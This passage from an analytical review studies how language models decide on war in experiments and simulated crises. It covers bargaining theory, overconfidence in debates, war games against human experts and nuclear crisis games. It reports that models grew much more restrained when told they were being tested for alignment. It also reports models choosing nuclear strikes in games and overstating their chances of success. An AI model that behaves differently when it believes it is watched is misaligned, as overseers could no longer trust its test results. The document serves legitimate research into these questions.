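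Testing many different offers a few times each would be more informative than testing two offers many times. DeepSeek's results suggest asking for scores both with and without a justification. Human participants should be assigned to the same sides and rate the same offers, because the published human studies used people with real loyalties, and an assigned side may produce a weaker bias in people too. If models on either side devalued the adversary's offers about as much as these participants did, that would be good evidence for the imitation hypothesis. If models marked down offers from China or Russia even when assigned to that country's side, that would be evidence of a learned association with those names.

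## Experiments on confidence in winning and the decision to start a war

War takes lives and money, so two governments that fight would usually have done better to agree on the same outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to agree. His model of bargaining also shows how much overconfidence would make a deal impossible.

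### How overconfidence removes the room for a deal

Suppose that states A and B both claim a territory, and that the winner of a war would take all of it. Call its value 1. A thinks it would win with probability *p*, and B thinks it would win with probability *r*. War would cost them *c*(A) and *c*(B), measured as shares of the territory's value. For a state that is indifferent to risk, war is then worth

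A: p − c(A)

B: r − c(B)

Neither state will accept a smaller share than this. A deal exists only if the two minimum shares add up to less than 1, which is the same as

p + r − 1 < c(A) + c(B)

The left side is the amount by which the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100%. When the states agree on the odds, it is zero, and any cost of war leaves room for a deal. In Fearon's example, two players divide $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each, and both prefer a split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 will satisfy both.

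Much smaller errors can have the same effect:

| A's estimate | B's estimate | Cost to each | Excess | Combined costs | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Yes |

In the third row, each state demands at least 0.55 of the territory. The demands add up to 1.10, more than the whole, so no deal is possible. Doubling the costs lowers each demand to 0.45, which makes a deal possible. Because Fearon measures costs relative to the value of winning, the same number of deaths leaves less room for error when the prize is larger.

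If only A is overconfident, as in the second row, the two countries can still agree, but only on terms that give A between 0.55 and 0.60. An unbiased A would have accepted anything above 0.40. Overconfidence can therefore benefit a country if its rival isn't overconfident too, which is close to Hanson's argument that the bias may be useful.

Fearon wanted to explain war between rational states, and he argues that two rational leaders with the same information should agree on each side's odds of winning. If the leaders' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%, either one side knows something the other doesn't, such as the strength of a secret weapon, or at least one leader is reasoning badly. Historians can seldom tell which, because leaders keep secrets and exaggerate their strength to get better terms. An experimenter can rule out private information by giving two language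 models the same information.

### What makes models more willing to start a war

Overconfidence would do little harm if the chance of winning did not affect models' decisions to fight. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured how much it does. Like his experiment on policies with different backers, this one changed details in a short text and asked for a score, but it varied several features of a case at once to measure how much each one affects the decision (a conjoint experiment).

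Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, played the leader of a country considering a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. The prompt gave analysts' forecasts of the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each forecast was either "low" or "high", which made 32 possible scenarios. The models rated their willingness to order the war from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely). Each model rated every scenario ten times with an extra sentence at the start of the prompt and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

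Each feature is high in half of the scenarios and low in the other half, with the other four features balanced between the halves. A feature's effect is therefore the average rating when it is high minus the average rating when it is low. Some models used more of the rating scale than others, so Chupilkin expressed each effect in standard deviations of that model's ratings.

| Feature set to "high" | Without the extra sentence | With it |
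|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Without the extra sentence, the models gave fighting a fairly low average rating of 20.72. The probability of success was the largest factor for 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims were the largest for the other three.

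This ranking doesn't show that models give more weight to winning than to lives, because "low" and "high" weren't defined. A model that interpreted a high probability of success as 95% and a high number of victims as a few thousand would react more to success than one that interpreted them as 60% and half a million.

### The effect of mentioning a test

The extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and all 20 models became less willing to fight. The smallest drop was about 5 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The largest was for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose rating fell from 26.83 to 0.06, so it refused almost every war.

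The sentence also changed which features counted most. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models, and success still had the largest effect for eight. Nine models switched from success to civilian victims, and none switched the other way. Success and domestic support, the two reasons in favour of war, had less effect on the models' choices, as did military victims and economic cost. Any change in the effect of civilian victims was too small to distinguish from chance.

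Ratings cannot fall below 0, so the lower average might have distorted these effects, but it can't explain the new order. This floor pushes the effects of different features closer together. If only the most favourable scenario scored above zero, for example, all five features would seem equally important. The floor would not make a weaker feature's effect larger than a stronger one's, as happened with civilian victims. It would also have narrowed the gap between the effect of success and those of the two weakest features, but that gap grew.

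Together, the forecasts also explained less of the variation in the models' ratings with the sentence included. In a balanced design like this one, an effect of *b* standard deviations accounts for b²/4 of that variation, so the five effects add up to about 63% without the sentence and 38% with it. The rest comes from differences between models, combinations of features and random variation.

Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. They may have taken the sentence as a hint about which answer he wanted, and he can't tell whether "tested", "alignment" or "human values" had the effect. People might also give more respectable answers if told that their values were being tested, but no people took part, so the experiment can't show whether the tendency is specific to machines. Either way, a model's restraint in an announced safety test is weak evidence of how it would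 advise a government. The ratings given without the sentence may not show how models behave in use either, because a model might guess that such an artificial question is a test.

### An earlier version with stated odds

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) had already run a similar experiment on older models, with numbers for most of the features. GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to use force in five situations that resembled recent or feared conflicts, such as toppling a government suspected of building weapons of mass destruction or seizing a self-governing island. Seven features with two levels each gave 128 versions of each situation, or 640 in all. The model rated each version 100 times, and its average rating was 34.9 out of 100.

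Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% raised the rating by 25.6 points. A chance of quick victory of at least 70% instead of at most 30% raised it by 22.9. International condemnation, deaths among the country's own troops, economic damage and civilian deaths each lowered it by between 5.7 and 8.9 points. Chupilkin concludes that these four factors influence the model less than support and victory. But "high" civilian deaths meant 10,000 or more and "low" meant up to 5,000, so even the low level could mean thousands of deaths. A wider gap might have had a larger effect. Together, the four factors lowered the rating by 28.8 points, more than the 22.9 points that a high chance of victory added.

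He then gave five models one of the situations, in which a great power considers invading a neighbour that is moving towards a rival alliance.

| Model | Mean rating | High chance of victory | High domestic support | Universal condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.7 | +24.9 | +26.4 | −8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.6 | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +3.9 | +6.2 | −9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | −7.7 | +18.7 | −7.6 |
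| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +9.4 | +13.5 | −6.6 |

The models differed widely, although Chupilkin describes these results as remarkably consistent. GPT-4o was almost never willing to invade. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was less willing to invade when victory was more likely, and Chupilkin suspects that it struggled with the scenario. A closing window of opportunity had the largest effect on Claude, adding 19.3 points to its willingness to invade.

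The chance of victory was not the largest factor for any of these five models, whereas it was for 17 of the 20 in 2026. Newer models may give more weight to success, but the prompt had also changed. The 2026 version left out international condemnation and the window of opportunity and described the dispute in only a few words, so the models had less information besides the forecasts. Nobody has separated these two explanations by giving both prompts to the same models.

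### Why the weight on success matters

Giving heavy weight to the chance of success is not a bias. In Fearon's model, the value of war rises one for one with the probability of winning, and a leader who ignored that probability would start hopeless wars. But the more weight a decision maker gives to an estimate, the more any error in it affects the decision.

GPT-4o mini's ratings give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Its rating rose by 22.9 points when the chance of victory rose by at least 40 percentage points, an average of at most 0.57 points per percentage point. If that rate were constant, overestimating the chance of victory by 15 percentage points would add at most 8.6 points, nearly enough to cancel the 8.9-point drop from universal condemnation.

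The models in these experiments could not be overconfident about winning, because the prompt gave them the forecast. In practice, a model might get its forecast from a government's analysts and pass on their overconfidence, or it might have to estimate the odds itself. We therefore need to know whether models overestimate their own side's chances.

### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Researchers have often asked models how sure they are that an answer is correct. Confidence in winning is different because the result also depends on an opponent. A model could judge accurately whether its answers to factual questions are correct and still overlook what a rival might do. Contests also make overconfidence easier to detect, because the two opponents' chances of winning have to add up to 100%.

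In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested how confident ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were of winning debates. Pairs of different models held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after every speech each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. In three further sets of 60 debates, each model argued against a copy of itself.

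| Opponents | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, ratings visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Two copies, chance stated to be 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

If the models were well calibrated as a group, every average in all three columns would be 50%. Instead, the models became more confident after reading their opponents' arguments. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished more than 75% confident of winning. In the last set, Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and confidence still rose by 7 points.

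In Fearon's formula, two sides that each expect to win with probability 0.833 have an excess of 0.67. Two states this confident could reach a deal only if their combined costs of war were more than two thirds of the value of the disputed territory.

Private information can explain little of this. Before the closing speech, both models had read the same opening speeches and rebuttals, and each lacked only the speech its opponent was writing. Bluffing is also an unlikely explanation, because the ratings hardly changed when the opponent could see them.

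The models seem mostly to have understood their ratings as probabilities, although Prasad and Nguyen asked them to treat the ratings as bets in dollars. Someone who can bet at even odds and thinks a win is 60% likely might reasonably stake everything, so a large bet doesn't necessarily show high confidence. But the models also explained their bets in private, and when an explanation in the debates between different models included a numerical estimate, it disagreed with the bet in only 9.4% of cases.

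The pattern resembles the human tendency to forget that competitors also have skills and plans. In another variant, Prasad and Nguyen told each model that it faced a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was again a copy. The models' initial confidence was 63.9%, almost the same as before, but it rose by 6.7 points during the debate instead of 11.1. Asking the models to consider why the opponent could win reduced the rise to about 3 points, but they still started at 67%.

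For a human comparison, Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. Models facing copies of themselves were about as confident, although Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at only 43%. Models facing different models were somewhat more confident than the students. The models' average confidence looks like a copy or mild exaggeration of the students', but their estimates varied much less, with a standard deviation of 8 points in debates between different models, compared with 35 among the students. The students may have known more about particular opponents, and they were not answering the same questions on the same motions, so this comparison can't settle how human the models' confidence is.

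### Evidence from 2026

These debates used models from early 2025 or before, and more recent studies have mostly measured confidence without an opponent. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, how likely they were to succeed. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. The estimates agents made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, even though they had less information beforehand.

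*Blind Spots* (2026) reports a similar test on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success before starting. All of them were overconfident, by 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) to 38 (the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B). On a harder set of tasks, their estimates fell by less than their success rates, so the gaps grew to between 15 and 41 points. The small models' estimates were less accurate in this test, but Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and model size in debates. Being a better judge of one's own work may therefore not help much in judging one's chances against an opponent.

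*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite against an opponent in a variant of chess in which a player can secretly move royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated the probability that each of several enemy pieces was the royal one. It captured 62 pieces to which it had given a probability above 50%. If those probabilities had been accurate, at least half of the pieces would have been royal, but only one was.

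This result is useful for the study of war because it concerns captures, and people who attacked without provocation in the 2006 war game were also especially likely to be overconfident. But Joshi measured confidence in a belief about the opponent, and a model could be wrong about the royal piece and still win. The result also depends mainly on one small model, which had ranked as the worst calibrated of 15 models on another benchmark. Joshi recorded only 8 to 24 such captures for each of the other configurations, too few for firm comparisons.

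### What crisis games have measured so far

Nobody appears to have published a crisis game in which models had to state their chance of winning. The closest evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. On every turn, before choosing an action, each model predicted its opponent's next action and stated its confidence in that prediction. Payne scored the possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, with a limited nuclear strike at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

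| Model | Average size of error | Actual minus predicted | Underestimated by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% |

A positive number in the third column means that opponents escalated further than the model predicted. The three models had no shared bias. GPT-5.2 predicted too much restraint, Gemini predicted too little, and Claude was nearly right on average. Payne reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for all three, but he calculated it only from turns on which a model had underestimated its opponent, so any forecaster who made such errors would show one. The averages also need some caution because the scores are much further apart at the nuclear end of the scale, so a few surprises there can outweigh many ordinary turns.

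Misjudging an opponent's next move differs from overrating one's own chances, and it can make escalation either more or less likely. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept predicting that its opponents would show restraint, showed restraint itself, and lost all four of its games against the other models. If this optimism affected its choices at all, it led to dovish errors. Payne suggests that Gemini's opposite error, predicting more escalation than occurred, may explain its aggressive responses.

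Claude came closer to showing overconfidence in one game. On the second-to-last turn, it held a large territorial lead and wrote that it was close to total victory. It expected GPT-5.2 to stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 instead threatened to strike major cities, and won. A single defeat can't show that Claude was overconfident, since a player who correctly estimates a 90% chance of winning will still lose one game in ten on average.

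Testing for overconfidence would only require asking each model, every turn, how likely it is to win. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, so he could have compared the answers with the results. The amount by which the two sides' answers add up to more than 100% would also give the excess in Fearon's formula, without knowing the true odds. The two models should receive the same briefing and answer privately, so that private information and bluffing could not explain the excess.

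The experimenter could then state the costs of war and let the models negotiate a division of the territory before fighting. If overconfidence causes wars between models as the formula predicts, talks should fail mainly when the excess is larger than the combined costs. Having people play the same roles would show whether models are more overconfident than people, and whether the same amount of overconfidence is as likely to end in war for both.

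## Crisis simulations played by both people and models

To test whether models are more hawkish than people, researchers have to give both the same briefing and options, because people might also escalate in a simulated crisis where a model does. Two studies that did this found no consistent difference in how hawkish people and models were, though both studies have flaws that could hide a difference. Payne's nuclear crises, discussed above, had no human players.

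### A standoff near Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a war game with 214 national security experts from the military, intelligence, government and academia, who worked in 48 teams. The experts played senior officials advising the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Small Chinese militia vessels were harassing an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and militia members had fired light weapons at a US helicopter. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis.

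The game had two moves. In the first, teams could select any of seven orders, from holding fire at all costs to firing on nearby Chinese vessels. Some orders concerned how far to rely on a new defence system that uses AI to pick targets. In the second move, the system had killed Chinese militia members, and teams could select from 14 responses, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and invasion. Every team faced this second crisis, whatever it had ordered in the first move.

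GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games, separately from the experts. A single model wrote a discussion among six officials and then stated the team's choices. The model was prompted to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave. Its choices are therefore predictions of what a human team would do, which may differ from the advice it would give an official.

Lamparth and colleagues compared how often experts and models chose each of the 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this count, the oldest model came closest to the experts. But 48 human teams are too few to reveal small differences, so the experts and models may also differ on some of these actions.

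Where the models differed from the experts, they were not always more aggressive. In the first move, all three ordered the ships to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI system choose targets while a human decided whether to fire. In the second move, all three more often expanded weapons production at home. GPT-3.5 also more often called up reserves or started a draft, and GPT-4o more often chose clandestine operations.

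Lamparth and colleagues also gave each team an aggressiveness score, the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, scaled by the number of actions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they stated their choices without writing a discussion first. Writing a discussion brought them closer to the experts' level. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as its discussions got longer. Payne later summarised the study as finding models significantly more aggressive than people, which fits GPT-4o better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

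The score is also a rough measure, and Lamparth and colleagues call their classification subjective. In the second move, 12 of the 14 responses count as aggressive, including collecting foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. Only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. A team that chooses diplomacy and deterrence scores zero. Adding foreign intelligence and an information campaign raises its score, even though neither involves force. Models that wrote discussions chose more actions than the experts did, so part of their aggressiveness may come simply from choosing more actions.

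The best evidence that some models were more hawkish comes from comparing the two moves. This table shows how often teams were aggressive in the second move, depending on what they did in the first.

| | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to abandon their initial restraint after the deaths. The 95% interval for the experts is 50% to 78%, so the difference is suggestive for those two models and too small to support a conclusion for GPT-4. These figures also depend on the same classification of actions.

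The models were more aggressive when the briefing included the president's priorities. The share of games in which GPT-3.5 ordered ships to fire on Chinese vessels rose by 17 percentage points, and GPT-4 ordered ships to hold fire less often. Surprisingly, avoiding escalation was one of the priorities, but it came last, and the first, protecting American lives, may have led the models to fire. The experts always saw the priorities, so we don't know whether people would have reacted the same way.

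### Discussions without disagreement

The simulated officials hardly argued. In the published samples, almost every official speaks once, gives a preferred option and agrees with the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that the players had to reach an agreement through discussion. In one of GPT-3.5's discussions, the officials say they will return to the options later but never do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions, with some debate about how far to trust the AI system.

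Writing the discussion still changed the models' choices. The longer it was, the less often they ordered ships to hold fire at all costs or to wait for the president's approval. Lamparth and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were not simply inventing arguments for a decision they had already made. The models may have been more aggressive because nobody in the discussion rejects anything. In one of GPT-4's samples, several officials propose different orders, and the chair combines three of them into the team's recommendation. A real committee that argued might have dropped some of those orders.

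Lamparth and colleagues also described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" in some games and an "aggressive sociopath" in others. This made no statistically significant difference to any model's choices in either move, and neither did the players' age, gender or professional background. Personality matters a lot among real officials, as Etheredge found at the State Department.

This result counts against a simple version of the imitation hypothesis. Pacifists and militarists write very different things about war, so a model that reproduced human attitudes should have written different meetings for them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o seem instead to have written a standard meeting of American officials regardless of who attended. The job titles in the prompt, such as Deputy Secretary of Defense, may have influenced the output more than the character descriptions did. Character descriptions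 may have more effect on newer models. In Payne's games, the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly cited that reputation as a reason for its moves.

### Agreement with student teams

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with graduate students who had played four simulations in courses at American universities. The simulations covered the Middle East, the dispute between the United States and China over trade and Taiwan, tensions over Greenland and the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and in every round chose one economic, one security and one political action, with three to six options for each. The wildfire simulation had one round and the others had two.

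The table shows how often each model chose exactly the same action as the students.

| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Someone choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. In the first round, four of the six models matched the students clearly more often than that. In the second round, all six matched them about as often as random choices would.

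Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops, but their method can't show this. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while each model received one prompt and made every country's decisions for both rounds at once. The fall in agreement may only mean that the students were reacting to results the models never received.

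Part of the fall also comes from comparing different simulations. The wildfire produced the highest agreement between models and students, and its 18 decisions count only towards the first round. Gemini matched the students on 34 of the 63 first-round decisions, or 54%. If 13 of those matches came from the wildfire, Gemini matched the students on 21 of the other 45 decisions, or 47%, and the fall to 33% would start from 47% instead of 54%.

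It's also hard to say what a good score would be, because each decision by the models was compared with only one choice by one group of students. A second class playing the same country might have agreed with the first only half the time. In that case, Gemini's and Claude's first-round choices would have been as close to the students' choices as another class's would be. Measuring how often human groups agree with each other would settle this.

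### Did the models escalate more than the students?

The instructors had rated each option's severity on six levels from "Low" to "Extreme". Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The increase was statistically significant for all six models. Its size ranged from 0.45 for Qwen to 0.76 for Mistral, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that every second-round choice was more severe than every first-round choice. Solopova and colleagues describe the students' increase as moderate.

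However, a player who chose more severe actions could have been making larger concessions rather than being more hawkish. The instructors rated lifting all tariffs on Chinese goods as "High", the same level as military operations against China. The wildfire also distorts this comparison, since disaster relief probably called for milder actions and counts only towards the first round. The options may also have become more severe between rounds, which would raise everyone's average.

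Individual decisions are easier to interpret. In the first round of the Taiwan simulation, the economic options for the United States were all hostile to China, so a more severe choice was also a more hawkish one.

| Economic action chosen for the United States | Severity | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Communist Party members | Low | Students, ChatGPT |
| Pressure on allies to limit trade with China | Low/Medium | Claude, Mistral, Qwen |
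| 10% cut in semiconductor technology exports | Medium | Gemini |
| 50% cut in semiconductor technology exports | Medium/High | Grok |

Five of the six models were harsher than the students here. The students also proposed a summit with China, while ChatGPT and Gemini only arranged a phone call. This is one group's turn in one simulation, but an analysis of how the chosen actions were worded partly agrees with it. In economic decisions, Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards sanctions and interference with supply chains, while the students, ChatGPT and Gemini more often chose closer cooperation with other countries. On security, people and models chose similar actions, mostly surveillance and exercises. Scoring every option as coercive or conciliatory would show directly whether the models were harsher than the students, and the existing data should be enough for this.

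The models' explanations sounded more peaceful than some of their choices. GPT-4o sorted the explanations by their main argument, and the largest category, "strategic stability and de-escalation", held 34% to 38% of each model's explanations. Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models reason in a cooperative, risk-averse way. But they defined this category to include deterrence and the balance of power, so it would include an explanation that justified a naval exercise as a warning to China. They also didn't compare the explanations with the students' reasons, and a hawkish student might well have talked about stability too.

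### Nuclear crises without human players

In the 21 games between Payne's three models, the players led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had the larger nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do. Each then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the other's choice.

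This table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels on Payne's scale.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for all-out war come from three cases, and only Gemini's was deliberate. Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. This is how GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, after choosing a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

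The first column overstates how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike on a military target, so a model that only made the threat still counts as reaching "limited nuclear use or higher". Payne reports only three cases where a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so at least one side probably did use one in most games.

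The figure people are most likely to have heard is 95%. Payne reports that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, and that in 95% both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. His university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), uses the figure for signalling and threats. Signalling is a much weaker result than use, because governments have signalled with nuclear weapons in real crises.

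The models also made no concessions in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Threats did little to change this. After an opponent used nuclear weapons or took an action that Payne ranks higher, a model de-escalated in only 14% or 18% of cases, depending on which of Payne's calculations is used.

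The rules of the game can explain this unwillingness to concede, even though such unwillingness is part of the definition of a hawkish bias. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who conceded would usually lose territory, and the rules did not reward peace, so an unbiased player who wanted to win would also have avoided concessions.

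No people played this game, so nobody knows whether they would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models did. Rivera and colleagues' 2024 simulations, in which models also escalated, had no human players either. Payne calls the models' rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, since no government has used a nuclear weapon in a war since 1945. But players in a game don't risk their lives and countries as real leaders do. Payne also acknowledges that history may mislead us, because we can only look back on crises that humanity survived.

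Human war games would be a better baseline. Lamparth and colleagues cite J. R. Emery's 2021 study of 1950s war games at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. When the US military tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational", but the computers used nuclear weapons more. The suggested explanation is that the computers lacked moral values and empathy. This supports the suspicion that people would have been more restrained than Payne's models, but the 1950s computer models weren't trained on human text, and the games had different rules from Payne's. A direct test would put people in Payne's scenarios with the same briefings, deadlines and rules for winning territory.

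### Reading the opponent

The announcements before each action let Payne examine how models judged an opponent whose actions didn't match its announcements. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. At middle levels of escalation, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks that GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for restraint and missed the possibility that Claude was exceeding its announcements on purpose.

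Explaining an opponent's behaviour by a personal flaw looks like the fundamental attribution error, but the briefings make this hard to test because they already described the opponent's character. One side read that its rival was erratic and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. The other read that it faced an imperialist power with an inexperienced leader obsessed with his image. A model that repeated these descriptions was using the intelligence it had, so the repetition does not show whether it would have been suspicious without the briefing.

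The accidents would make a better test. They occurred in 86% of games, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Each nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident. If Payne had asked the opponents how likely each escalation was to have been accidental, he could have compared their answers with the true rate. Answers far below that rate would mean that the opponents gave too little weight to circumstances. People in the same position could answer the same question.

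Some of the worst misjudgments don't require a bias. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, though it sometimes threatened more than it carried out. Most forecasters would have expected the restraint to continue, and Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's latest threats were a bluff. Gemini lost when GPT-5.2 launched its strikes.

### Deadlines and last-minute gambles

Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The table's win counts exclude games that a model played against a copy of itself. Its averages use Payne's scale, on which 100 is all-out conventional war and 125 is the first nuclear signal.

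| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 played very differently when there was a deadline. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. These totals count a game against itself as two games, one for each side. In a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

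This resembles the human tendency to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. But according to the briefing for the mineral contest, whoever held more territory at the end would win everything, so gambling made sense for GPT-5.2 if its only goal was to win, as it did for the losing coach in Payne's earlier experiment. The game could reveal a bias only if it penalized nuclear war enough to make accepting defeat the better option, at least for an impartial observer.

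Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadlines from the stories that came with them. The games without a deadline concerned alliances and the rise of a rival power. In the games with a deadline, one briefing warned that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation", and another said that "all options must be considered" to prevent the regime's destruction. Claude and Gemini read the same stories and escalated about as much as they did without a deadline, so neither the deadline nor the story affects every model in this way. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline or the story changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

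### Experts are not impartial observers

Even a well-matched comparison would only measure how models differ from the people who took part, and experts have biases too. For example, if an impartial observer would order ships to fire in 10 out of 100 versions of a crisis, experts in 30, and a model in 20 (invented numbers), the model would be less hawkish than the experts but still biased. If the model also fired in 30, it would match the experts exactly and share their bias. The experts in the Taiwan game mostly had an American perspective, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, and Chinese officers might have chosen very differently.

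Similar totals can also hide different reasons. Experts might hold fire because they fear a wider war, while a model might do so because "hold fire unless fired upon" is a familiar phrase in rules of engagement. Changing the facts of the scenario can reveal such differences. Lamparth and colleagues varied how accurate the AI system was, how well its crew was trained and whether China wanted to escalate. China's intentions affected the choices of the experts and all three models, while the system's accuracy affected neither the experts' choices nor the models'. The crew's training made a detectable difference only to GPT-3.5, even though that model had matched the experts on the most actions.

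The total number of escalatory choices also can't show which bias is at work, so both people and models would need to state their chances of success as well as their choices. If models and experts attacked equally often, but only the experts were overconfident, the models would be attacking for a different reason.

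## Experiments on wording, language and other changes that should not matter

Researchers can also change details that should not affect a decision, such as the order of the options or the language of the briefing. If such a change barely affects people but makes a model more or less likely to choose force, the model's shift probably does not come from a copied human bias. Researchers need a human comparison group to draw this conclusion, because people also respond to some details that should not matter, such as whether outcomes are worded as gains or losses.

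Few of these experiments included people. The clearest one that did was about moral decisions in general, not war.

### Inaction and the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide or report unethical practices. Their first study gave 13 dilemmas to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, which exaggerated a human tendency known as omission bias. In nine further problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than people. Neither result suggests a general tendency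 towards aggression.

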